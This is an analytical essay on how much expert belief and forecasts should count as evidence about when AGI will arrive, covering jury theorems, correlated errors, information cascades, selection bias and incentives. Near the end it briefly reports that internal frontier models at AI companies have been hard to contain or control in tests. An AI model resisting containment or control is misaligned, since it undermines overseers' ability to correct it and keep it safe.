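Critics often draw a comparison with religion. Hinduism has more than a billion followers, including many scientists, professors and philosophers, but very few non-Hindus take this as a strong reason to think that Hindu teachings about the universe are true. Christianity and Islam have even more followers, including many brilliant people. The critics ask why the sincere belief of a few thousand clever people in AI should then be a reason to expect AGI.

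The comparison with religion does refute one version of the argument from agreement, that a belief must be true if many intelligent, sincere and well-read people hold it. The major religions contradict one another on important points, so whichever religion is right, if any is, a very large number of such people must be wrong on those points. Goldman also thinks numbers aren't enough, and writes that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't think a novice should trust the creationists more.

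The likelihood ratio explains why counting believers is a poor way to judge whether a religion is true. People's religion depends heavily on where they were born and what their parents believed. A clever child of devout parents has a good chance of growing up devout whether or not the doctrine is true. Her belief is like the statement of the habitual optimist, whose probabilities were 0.95 and 0.90. A religion may still be true, and its believers may have good arguments or experiences to offer, but their belief alone is weak evidence for someone else.

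This objection does not apply to opinions that would probably have been different if the facts were different. Astronomers' predictions of eclipses are strong evidence because astronomers would have predicted other dates if the moon's orbit were different. Beliefs about AGI are somewhere in between. Researchers can watch AI systems succeed or fail at new tasks, and many of them would presumably expect AGI later if progress had stalled in 2023. But people also pick up beliefs about AGI from colleagues and friends, and someone who takes a job at an AI company may come to expect AGI soon in much the same way others acquire a religion. To the extent that this happens, the critics' comparison is fair.

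The claims also differ in their starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 10% chance to 18%, but it raises a one-in-a-million chance to only two in a million. Many religious and paranormal claims conflict with well-established science, so a listener who accepts that science can give them a very low starting probability. AGI does not conflict with it. A listener can therefore assign the same likelihood ratio to an AI researcher's belief in AGI and another person's belief in telepathy, and still take only the researcher's claim seriously.

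To judge how much one person's belief in AGI tells us, it helps to ask what would have led them to say something else. The AI Futures forecasters have at least moved their dates in both directions as new evidence came in. That doesn't prove their forecasts accurate, since someone who followed every change of mood in the field would also move their dates. But someone who has predicted the same near date for years, whatever AI systems could do at the time, gives us much less reason to update.

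## Why many people agreeing may add little

Hearing one researcher say that AGI will arrive soon might reasonably raise a listener's estimate of the chance that it will from 10% to 18%. But people who argue from agreement can point to thousands of such opinions, and under the right conditions even weak pieces of evidence add up to near-certainty.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the classic result about this in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* sets out, his theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, and he assumed that the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and one voter's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more or less likely. For an odd number n of voters, the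 probability that the majority is right is then:

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, rising to about 98% in a group of 101 and approaching 100% as the group grows. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

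Numbers do the same for the listener who starts at 10%. Suppose ten researchers say "soon", each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and their opinions are independent. The ratios multiply:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 2^{10}=\frac{1024}{9}\approx 114$$

Odds of 114 to 1 are a probability of about 99%. But if nine of the ten only repeat what the first one told them, the listener has heard one opinion ten times, and his estimate should stay at 18%.

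Researchers who disagree also change the odds that AGI is coming soon. The researcher in the earlier example would say "not soon" with probability 0.2 if AGI were coming soon and 0.6 if it weren't, so a "not soon" from her divides the odds by 3. If five independent researchers like her say "soon" and three say "not soon", the odds rise by a factor of only 32/27, and the listener goes from 10% to about 12%.

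Condorcet's assumptions look much less plausible for a real panel. If each voter is right 60% of the time, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 1.5, and each opposing vote cancels one out. When 100 experts split 60 to 40, the majority has 20 votes left over, which multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300. Someone who first thought both answers equally likely would then have to be more than 99.9% sure that the 60 were right. Hardly anyone would be that sure after a 60–40 split among AI experts, and they would be right not to be, because the calculation treats each expert's vote as independent evidence.

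### When a second opinion counts

People can agree often and still be independent. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that if two people each answer five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly, they must agree on at least two thirds of them, simply because both are reliable. Agreement may add little when people tend to make the same mistakes.

Goldman gives an exact condition. Suppose X believes a claim H, and a listener then learns that Y believes it too. Y's belief adds evidence for H only if:

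$$P(\text{Y believes H}\mid\text{X believes H, H true})>P(\text{Y believes H}\mid\text{X believes H, H false})$$

For Y's agreement to add evidence, Y must be less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. The followers of Goldman's guru fail this test because they accept everything the guru says. A disciple who accepts 80% of the guru's true opinions and 80% of the false ones also fails. So people can sometimes disagree with their source and still add no evidence. In one of Barnett's examples, a student copies his classmate's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Similarly, someone who takes a famous forecaster's date and adds five years to be safe provides little or no new evidence.

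People's judgments can also be dependent even if they have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by how the birds strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If they all judge a chicken to be male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as after the first person's judgment. Forecasters who extend the same graph are in nearly the same position, even if they have never spoken to each other.

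### How many independent opinions a crowd is worth

Most forecasters are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. For numerical estimates, such as the year in which AGI will arrive, a standard formula covers the cases in between. Suppose n people make equally accurate, unbiased estimates, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If one person's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance:

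$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are worth 100/30.7, or about three. Adding more people hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
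|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three independent opinions, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the listener's probability from 10% to 47%, whereas ten would raise it to 99%.

Finding people whose errors have different causes helps more than adding people like those already asked. If two groups of 50 have errors that correlate at 0.3 within each group and not at all between them, their forecasts are worth about 6.4 independent estimates. That is nearly twice as much as a single group of 100 with the same correlation. A few well-informed people outside the usual circles may therefore add more than another hundred inside them. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody yet knows the errors in AGI forecasts or how correlated they are.

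### Information cascades

Dependence can arise even when everyone starts with separate information and reasons well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed this with a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. At the outset, adopting is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal that is right with some probability, say 60%. They can see what everyone before them did, but not their signals.

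The first person follows her signal. If the second person's signal agrees with her decision, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose both of them adopt. The third person can work out that the first had a good signal, and that the second either had one too or had a bad one and flipped a coin. Two adoptions in a row happen 48% of the time if adopting is good and 28% of the time if it is bad, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favor of adopting. A bad signal of her own has a ratio of only 1.5 against adopting, so she should adopt whether her signal is good or bad.

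The fourth person therefore learns nothing about her signal from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, so he adopts as well, and so does everyone after him. Economists call this an informational cascade. A cascade of rejections starts in the same way. If the first two people make different choices, the process starts again with the third. If signals are right 60% of the time, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

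When adopting is good, each pair of people starts a correct cascade with probability 0.48 and a wrong one with probability 0.28, and otherwise leaves the matter open. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore:

$$\frac{0.28}{0.48+0.28}\approx 0.37$$

If each person alone would be wrong 40% of the time, a million sensible people who decide in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, do barely better than one person. A majority vote among 101 of them, each voting independently, would be wrong only 2% of the time. Together, the million people have the information they need, but nearly all of it stays private.

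Cascades form because people see others' decisions but not the signals behind them. If they could also see the signals, each one would add to what the group knows, and a long enough run of contrary signals would change the group's mind. Letting someone with slightly better information than the rest go first can also do harm. The second person then does best to defer to her, as does everyone after him, so the whole group relies on one signal.

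A cascade is based on so little information that a small amount of new public information can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse than their old corn.

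The model only partly fits opinions about AGI. In such models, groups generally reach the right answer if people can choose from a continuous range, as they can when they forecast a year or a probability. Someone who answers 2037 when everyone else says 2035 reveals a little of her private view. But people often hear only that a respected colleague "has short timelines", or that he has left a university for an AI company, and such coarse information could easily start a cascade. Investors who watch each other's deals may face the same problem. Scepticism can spread this way too. If researchers once avoided the subject of AGI because their colleagues did, their silence was little evidence that AGI was far off.

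### Whom forecasters rely on

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline have worked to form their own view. If so, people are treating each other's dates as separate evidence when those dates come from the same ten or so people.

A small survey that month gave the suspicion some support. In it, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites where people often debate AI risk, named the people they deferred to most about timelines. The two most common answers were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and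 Karnofsky together when they allowed for people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so even these few names were not all separate sources.

Many respondents said they relied on their own judgement, which is evidence against Clarke's suspicion, but probably weaker evidence than it seems. People like to have a view of their own, and it is hard to say how much thought turns a borrowed view into an independent one. One reader of the results admitted that dates from Cotra and Kokotajlo had strongly affected even opinions that felt independent. The respondents were also volunteers, and they were not a sample of AI researchers, let alone company heads or investors. The survey shows that deference was common in one community in 2022, but it provides little evidence about anyone else.

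Several of the best-known forecasts in 2026 rely on the same measurements. The AI Futures Project changed its dates in both April and November largely because of METR's findings. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how long a task AI would be able to handle on METR's measure by the end of the year. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave almost the same answer. These groups know very different amounts about AI, so they presumably agreed because they were extending the same trend line. They were much further apart on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to other work, everyone who relied on them will be wrong in the same direction.

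Survey organisers can also introduce an error that respondents share. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The panelists had seen a figure of 2% for the current share, but a later version of the study behind it gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the panelists made their forecasts by estimating growth from 2%, all of those forecasts are probably too low for the same reason, and recruiting more panelists would not have corrected the error.

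Personal ties are harder to measure. Goldman thinks it is extremely common for two people in the same field to have picked up ideas from the same third expert, even if neither has influenced the other. Many of the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* see the same internal results and talk to one another, so they don't amount to 1,171 independent opinions.

### What disagreement shows

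The forecasts of LEAP's experts vary widely, which we would not expect if everybody were copying the same few people. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts to the uncertainty of individual experts and 51% to disagreement between experts. In 2025, for example, a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Most of the experts also rejected the dates that the heads of AI companies were giving, so they are clearly not just repeating what the companies tell them.

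Disagreement on this scale rules out wholesale copying. It doesn't show that the experts' errors are independent, because forecasts can be widely scattered around the wrong date. Each person's error has a part that the whole panel shares and a part of its own. If the shared part typically has size s and the individual part size d, the correlation is:

$$\rho=\frac{s^2}{s^2+d^2}$$

The scatter of the forecasts shows how large the forecasters' individual errors are, but not how large an error they all share. If the forecasts scatter by about ten years, a shared error of six and a half years is enough to give a correlation of 0.3 between the forecasters' errors.

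A shared error of that size is plausible. The AI Impacts survey's median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, so whenever such machines arrive, at least one of the two medians will be off by six and a half years or more.

More scatter among the forecasts wouldn't make the panel's average more accurate. If they scattered by twenty years instead of ten, the correlation would fall to about 0.1, and a large panel would be equivalent to about ten independent people instead of three. But each of those people would be much less accurate, and the panel's average would still typically be off by six and a half years.

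Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy. Their agreement would be good evidence if the professions had reached similar answers through different reasoning, but it could also happen if they had all read the same reports. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone, and the panelists' written reasons, which run to hundreds of thousands of words, are a better source of evidence.

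### Followers who check what they repeat

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people who rely on a source can still add evidence if they use their own judgement in deciding to rely on it. Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam in which Anna and Beth give opposite answers and Chad copies Beth's. If Chad checked the answer first, or at least made sure that Beth was good at logic, Beth's answer has some support that Anna's lacks.

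How much the checking is worth depends on how often it would have caught a mistake. Suppose that Beth gets five in six yes-or-no questions right, and that Chad finds and corrects half of her mistakes without adding any of his own. If they end up with the same answer, the probability that it is right is:

$$\frac{5/6}{5/6+(1/6)(1/2)}=\frac{10}{11}\approx 0.91$$

Beth's answer alone would have been right 83% of the time. If Chad had worked independently and been as good as Beth, their agreement would have raised this to 96%. If he had caught only one in ten of her mistakes, their agreement would have raised it to just 85%.

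Many readers of a report on AGI timelines can check its data and arithmetic. It is much harder to notice that the report has extrapolated the wrong trend, because nobody has seen how any trend relates to the arrival of AGI. A report can therefore pass hundreds of careful checks and still be wrong at the most important step, which is choosing the trend.

David Coady goes further than Lackey and defends some followers who don't check the claim at all. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he rejects Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. He has also argued that people can be good at recognising who knows a subject, even when they adopt that person's conclusions wholesale. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists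 relied on a few colleagues for the claim that humans are warming the planet, they would know which colleagues do good work, so their choice of whom to believe would be evidence for the claim.

This reply is weaker for AGI timelines, because people have little to go on when they choose whom to believe. They can look at a forecaster's general ability and short-term predictions, but otherwise they mostly have to judge whether the forecast sounds plausible. Coady defends rumours on the grounds that people filter out implausible ones before passing them on. Alexandra raises a similar problem with this defence, which is that false rumours will sound plausible to a group that shares false beliefs. Rumours in workplaces, however, tend to be accurate and to become more so as they spread. Alexandra suggests that this is because workers have a stake in the truth, some of them have relevant information,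 and they know who is reliable. For the same reasons, gossip inside an AI company about what an unreleased model can do may be fairly trustworthy, but gossip about when AGI will arrive is less so, because nobody at the company knows the answer.

Barnett adds that when people follow a source they have vetted, the evidence is their good opinion of it. A listener who already knows that many able people trust Cotra's work on timelines learns nothing more when each of them repeats her date.

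### Shared evidence and copied conclusions

Using the same evidence as someone else is different from copying their conclusion. Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language overview of this debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describes two experts who separately read the same new book and come to believe its claim. Both depend on the book, but each has judged it with their own knowledge of the field, so a novice has more reason to believe the claim after hearing from both experts than from only one.

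Mowshowitz, Tadepalli and the AI Futures forecasters all used METR's November report as evidence. They drew different conclusions from it, so all of them had evidently thought about what it implied.

Good forecasters can hardly avoid sharing sources. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the competence and the independence that most such theorems require. This is partly because people become competent by learning the relevant facts, which are largely the same for everyone. An AI forecaster who had never looked at METR's data would be more independent of the others but would probably make worse forecasts.

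If a hundred careful people study the same evidence and agree about it, a listener can be fairly confident that they have read it correctly, but their agreement doesn't improve the evidence. If millions of chicken-sexers use the same method, and it identifies a chick's sex correctly 90% of the time, their agreement doesn't raise its accuracy above 90%. Nobody knows how accurate the methods for forecasting AGI are. If the hundred people have only copied a conclusion, the listener can't even be confident that anyone has read the evidence correctly.

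Asking people where their dates come from can often show which of these has happened. If someone hears "soon" from eight people, he may learn that five of them took it from the same report without examining it and the other three worked it out separately. He then has four independent sources, the report and those three people. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2, his estimate that AGI will arrive soon should rise from 10% to 64%, whereas eight independent sources would have raised it to 97%.

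## Who becomes an expert and what they gain from saying it

Even when experts form their opinions independently, the ones we hear from may not be representative. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely than others to go into AI research, answer surveys about its future and attract journalists' attention. Many of them also benefit from predicting an early date.

### Who goes into AI research

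AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts from the idea that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic are especially likely to work on AGI. Experts would then predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge. Similarly, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, although most philosophers don't.

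Suppose, as before, that a well-informed person says "soon" with probability 0.8 if AGI is coming soon and 0.4 if it isn't. Suppose also that people who would say "soon" are k times as likely as the rest to enter the field. For someone in the field, the likelihood ratio of "soon" is then:

$$\frac{0.8k/(0.8k+0.2)}{0.4k/(0.4k+0.6)}=2\times\frac{0.4k+0.6}{0.8k+0.2}$$

The table applies this to a listener who starts at 10%.

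| k | Likelihood ratio of "soon" | Estimate after "soon" | Estimate after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 2.0 | 18% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 16% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 13% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11% | 2.0% |

The ratio never falls below 1, however large k becomes. A large k can therefore make an expert's prediction that AGI will arrive soon almost no evidence for that view, but can't make it evidence that AGI is far off. An expert's prediction that AGI won't arrive soon becomes stronger evidence, because few people who think that way join the field.

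The data on how strong this filter is are old and sparse. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* grouped public predictions made since 2000 according to who made them, and took from each the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. The median was 2033 for AGI researchers (13 statements), 2051 for other AI researchers (16), 2031 for futurists (6) and 2101 for everyone else (6). A separate survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

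AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. For AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers, that limit would be about two decades. Some of the gap may come from expertise, since people who work on AGI might know something that others don't. But if expertise made people expect AGI later, it would hide part of the bias, and the limit would be too low.

Later forecasts suggest that expertise explains some of the gap between insiders and outsiders. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares two groups of proven forecasters who used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, superforecasters without much knowledge of AI gave it a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. In 2023, a group called Samotsvety, whose members had followed AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out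 between the two forecasts, but the difference still looks largely like the result of selecting people interested in AI. By spring 2026, however, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel had a slightly earlier median than the panel's experts. Outsiders would have had little reason to move towards the insiders' forecasts if the two groups had differed only in temperament.

People who work on AGI are probably less strongly selected for already believing in it than they were in 2000. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". Hardly anyone would have accepted that reputation without believing in AGI. In Heaven's 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, *Are you feeling it?*, Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, jokes that working on it is now what your grandma tells you to do to get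 a job. People who join for the salary needn't already believe in AGI, but once they have joined, they have a financial reason to believe in it.

### Who answers the survey

The best evidence on survey response comes from the 2023 round of ESPAI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that about 15% of the roughly 18,500 people they reached responded. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to choose whether to take part based on their opinions, and paid $50 for a survey that typically took 16 minutes.

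They also looked up public information on random samples of people who had and hadn't responded. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The survey therefore included relatively few people from companies, who are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems. But forecasts didn't differ significantly with citations or years in the field, so the shortage of senior people probably had little effect on the result. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia responded slightly less often than average. Correcting for that would make the combined forecast perhaps a year earlier.

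A more worrying possibility is that people who care about AGI were more likely to answer the survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and Grace and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that committed believers did not dominate. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because about 1,100 respondents had thought either "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and 71% of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. Interest clearly correlates with opinions about danger, but it is less clear whether it correlates with predicting early dates.

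Some critics distrust the survey because AI Impacts, which ran it, has ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a threat to human survival. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers their complaints. Two funders of work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the survey. Katja Grace, its lead author, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction. The funders could have influenced which questions the survey asked, but hardly how thousands of researchers answered them, and the questions and anonymised data are public.

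Even a sample that leans towards believers doesn't always produce an unusual date. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about when computers would be capable of subjective experience. They found participants largely through research groups and professional contacts, and warn that people who take the idea seriously were probably over-represented. The participants' median year for a 50% chance was 2050, the same year that a broader sample of AI researchers had given. This is only one survey, and it didn't ask about AGI, but its result fits with ESPAI's own checks. A k between 1 and 1.5 seems about right for survey response.

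### Whom journalists quote

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. Readers therefore see predictions centred on the 2020s, although the whole group's expectations centre on 2050.

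This filter can mislead readers more than the others, because they don't know how many people were left out. Suppose a journalist rings ten researchers, each of whom has a 0.8 chance of saying "soon" if AGI is coming soon and a 0.4 chance if it isn't. She prints three quotes that say "soon" whenever she can find three. If AGI is coming soon, she will almost certainly find them, but if it isn't, she will still find them 83% of the time. Her article therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises a reader's probability that AGI is coming soon from 10% to 12%. Three researchers picked at random who all said "soon" would have raised it to 47%.

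It is hard to tell how strong this filter has been. Public predictions by AI researchers who don't work on AGI had a median of 2051, while the 2016 ESPAI survey, which invited researchers whether or not they had ever spoken about AGI, gave 2061. If the typical public prediction dates from about 2006, both dates were about 45 years away when people gave them, so the filter may have made little difference among ordinary researchers. It probably has more effect on today's news coverage, which focuses heavily on a handful of company heads.

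### What people gain from their forecasts

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps the heads of AI companies raise capital, hire staff and get politicians to listen. A senior executive at one AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. The executive said that nobody could recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street if AGI were any further off, and that there would be no point if it were nearly here.

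Safety researchers gain importance and grants when people believe AGI is near. One who decided that AGI was fifty years away would be admitting that much of her work could wait. Still, people in this field sometimes publish forecasts that go against those interests. Redwood Research doubted Anthropic's predicted date, and one of the AI Futures forecasters moved his median later during 2025.

Critics have stakes too. An academic who has argued for years that current methods can't lead to AGI would lose some standing if they did, and people who study the harms AI does today compete for attention with people who warn about AGI. *At tech mag*, which welcomed Heaven's article, appeared on Mind Matters, a site that asks readers to support its work "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". A writer there would find it awkward to say that machines would soon match people at everything.

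We have no measurements of these incentives' effects comparable to Goldman's figures for drug research. The companies surely have the largest financial incentive, but we can't tell from its size how much it affects their forecasts.

### The charge of hype

Heaven calls AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory", though he admits the analogy is imperfect. The best part of his argument doesn't require anyone to lie. Nobody has agreed on what counts as AGI, so companies can keep saying they are close to it for as long as investors will pay. People who predict a date lose little when it passes without AGI. When GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025, they moved their dates back instead of questioning whether language models could lead to AGI at all. If a company head would say "within a few years" whatever he saw in the laboratory, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gives us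 no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Warnings can serve the same purpose as promises. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. A Noema essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, says that talk of superintelligence spreads because a well-resourced movement has given it "money and access to power". The essay also denies that experts broadly agree on the urgency of superintelligence.

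Heaven is too hard on people who change their dates. Someone who expected a big advance and got a small one should push their forecast back, but giving up on AGI would usually be an overreaction. Pushing the date back a year every year would be a much better sign of hype. Heaven also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who says there isn't any evidence that AGI is coming. That claim is much harder to defend after the measurements of 2026.

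The usual reply to the charge of hype is that insiders know more. 80,000 Hours accepts that company leaders are selected for being bullish and want to raise money, but points out that they have the best view of the next generation of systems. Private evidence of this kind does exist. METR's evaluators had deep access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times around that estimate. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers can rely on an outsider's judgement of the private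 evidence but can't check that evidence themselves.

Both the charge and the reply can be partly right. Imagine a company head who, when he is candid, says "soon" with probability 0.9 if AGI is coming soon and 0.2 if it isn't. With probability m he isn't candid and says "soon" regardless. His "soon" then has the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{m+0.9(1-m)}{m+0.2(1-m)}$$

If m is 0, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and the listener's probability rises from 10% to 33%. If m is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.6, and the probability rises to 15%. If m is 0.8, the ratio is about 1.2, and the probability barely changes.

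### When a statement costs the speaker something

If the same company head says "not soon", he must be speaking candidly, because his motive could only lead him to say "soon". The factor (1 − m) then appears in both probabilities and cancels out. His statement therefore divides the odds that AGI is coming soon by 8, however strong his motive is, and the listener's probability should fall from 10% to about 1.4%.

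American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because a reasonable person would not have said something so damaging to themselves unless it were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that this covers only the parts of a confession that actually harm the speaker. That restriction is useful for judging AI companies' announcements, which reach investors, regulators, recruits and rivals at once, because a sentence that hurts a company with one audience can help it with another.

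Google DeepMind's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but humans were still involved. The first finding was convenient for the company in a risk assessment, because reporting a large acceleration there would have given regulators and its own safety staff a reason to ask for more safeguards. The same finding seems to go against the company's interest with investors, because its rivals were telling them how much AI had sped up their own work.

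The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. Google had released four of them in five weeks. This was a convenient answer to give investors and recruits. The October report, as described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could help with many steps, and even with releasing several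 variants quickly, without speeding up the whole research process much. Neither statement clearly ran against the speaker's interest, so neither deserves extra weight on that ground. The report is probably the better evidence because it includes measurements.

Dario Amodei's announcement on November 30 is a stronger case, because it involved actions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. Anthropic had been public for only eleven days, going by the date in the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and holding back products that customers would pay for was unlikely to please its new shareholders.

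Some of the sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, though. Smaller-scale research continues, and the AI Futures Project, responding to the post, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to maintain, and a model that needs extra precautions sounds powerful. The pause in releases is harder to explain as marketing, since it gives up revenue. It is fairly good evidence that Amodei means what he says about the danger. He could still be wrong, because people can make sacrifices for false beliefs, including ones they came to hold partly because it suited them.

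Axios's November 24 report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), should be split into separate claims, as the Supreme Court suggested. It says that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. That claim flatters the companies, so it deserves less weight, as usual. The report also says that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest ones can be safely released. These claims deserve more weight because they could reduce the companies' sales, invite regulation, and lose money for employees who own shares.

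The employees' reported doubts are also a selected sample, because alarmed staff have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand. The companies' answers give the story a little support. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If they had thought the story baseless, they would more likely have said so. None of this gives a date for AGI, but insiders would be less likely to have such worries if their best models were only slightly better than the public ones.

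### How large the discount should be

We can get some idea of m by comparing what companies say about themselves with what outsiders find when they get access. In its filing for investors before its shares went on sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Reaching it means AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI is now doing some of that research. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On this point, the company claimed less than an informed outsider thought it could.

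This comparison counts against the view that companies always exaggerate how fast they are moving, but one comparison can't settle the matter. Cotra works at METR, though not on this report, and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic could be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, and it might also have preferred not to declare that it had crossed a line in its own safety policy. Companies are unlikely to be sued over a false forecast of when AGI will arrive, so m is probably higher for those forecasts.

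The discount can also be expressed in years, but published estimates differ widely. AI Impacts thinks selection makes predictions too early by something on the order of decades. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than company leaders expect, but maybe only by a few years. Much of this difference may come from how one applies the old gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers to current forecasts. Assuming their predictions typically date from about 2006, AGI researchers put human-level AI 27 years away and other AI researchers put it 45 years away. If a company head says that AGI is three years away, adding the 18-year difference gives 21 years, while lengthening the forecast in the same proportion gives only five. The proportional correction seems more natural, since nobody can be 18 years too optimistic about next year's models, but the old data can't show that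 it is right.

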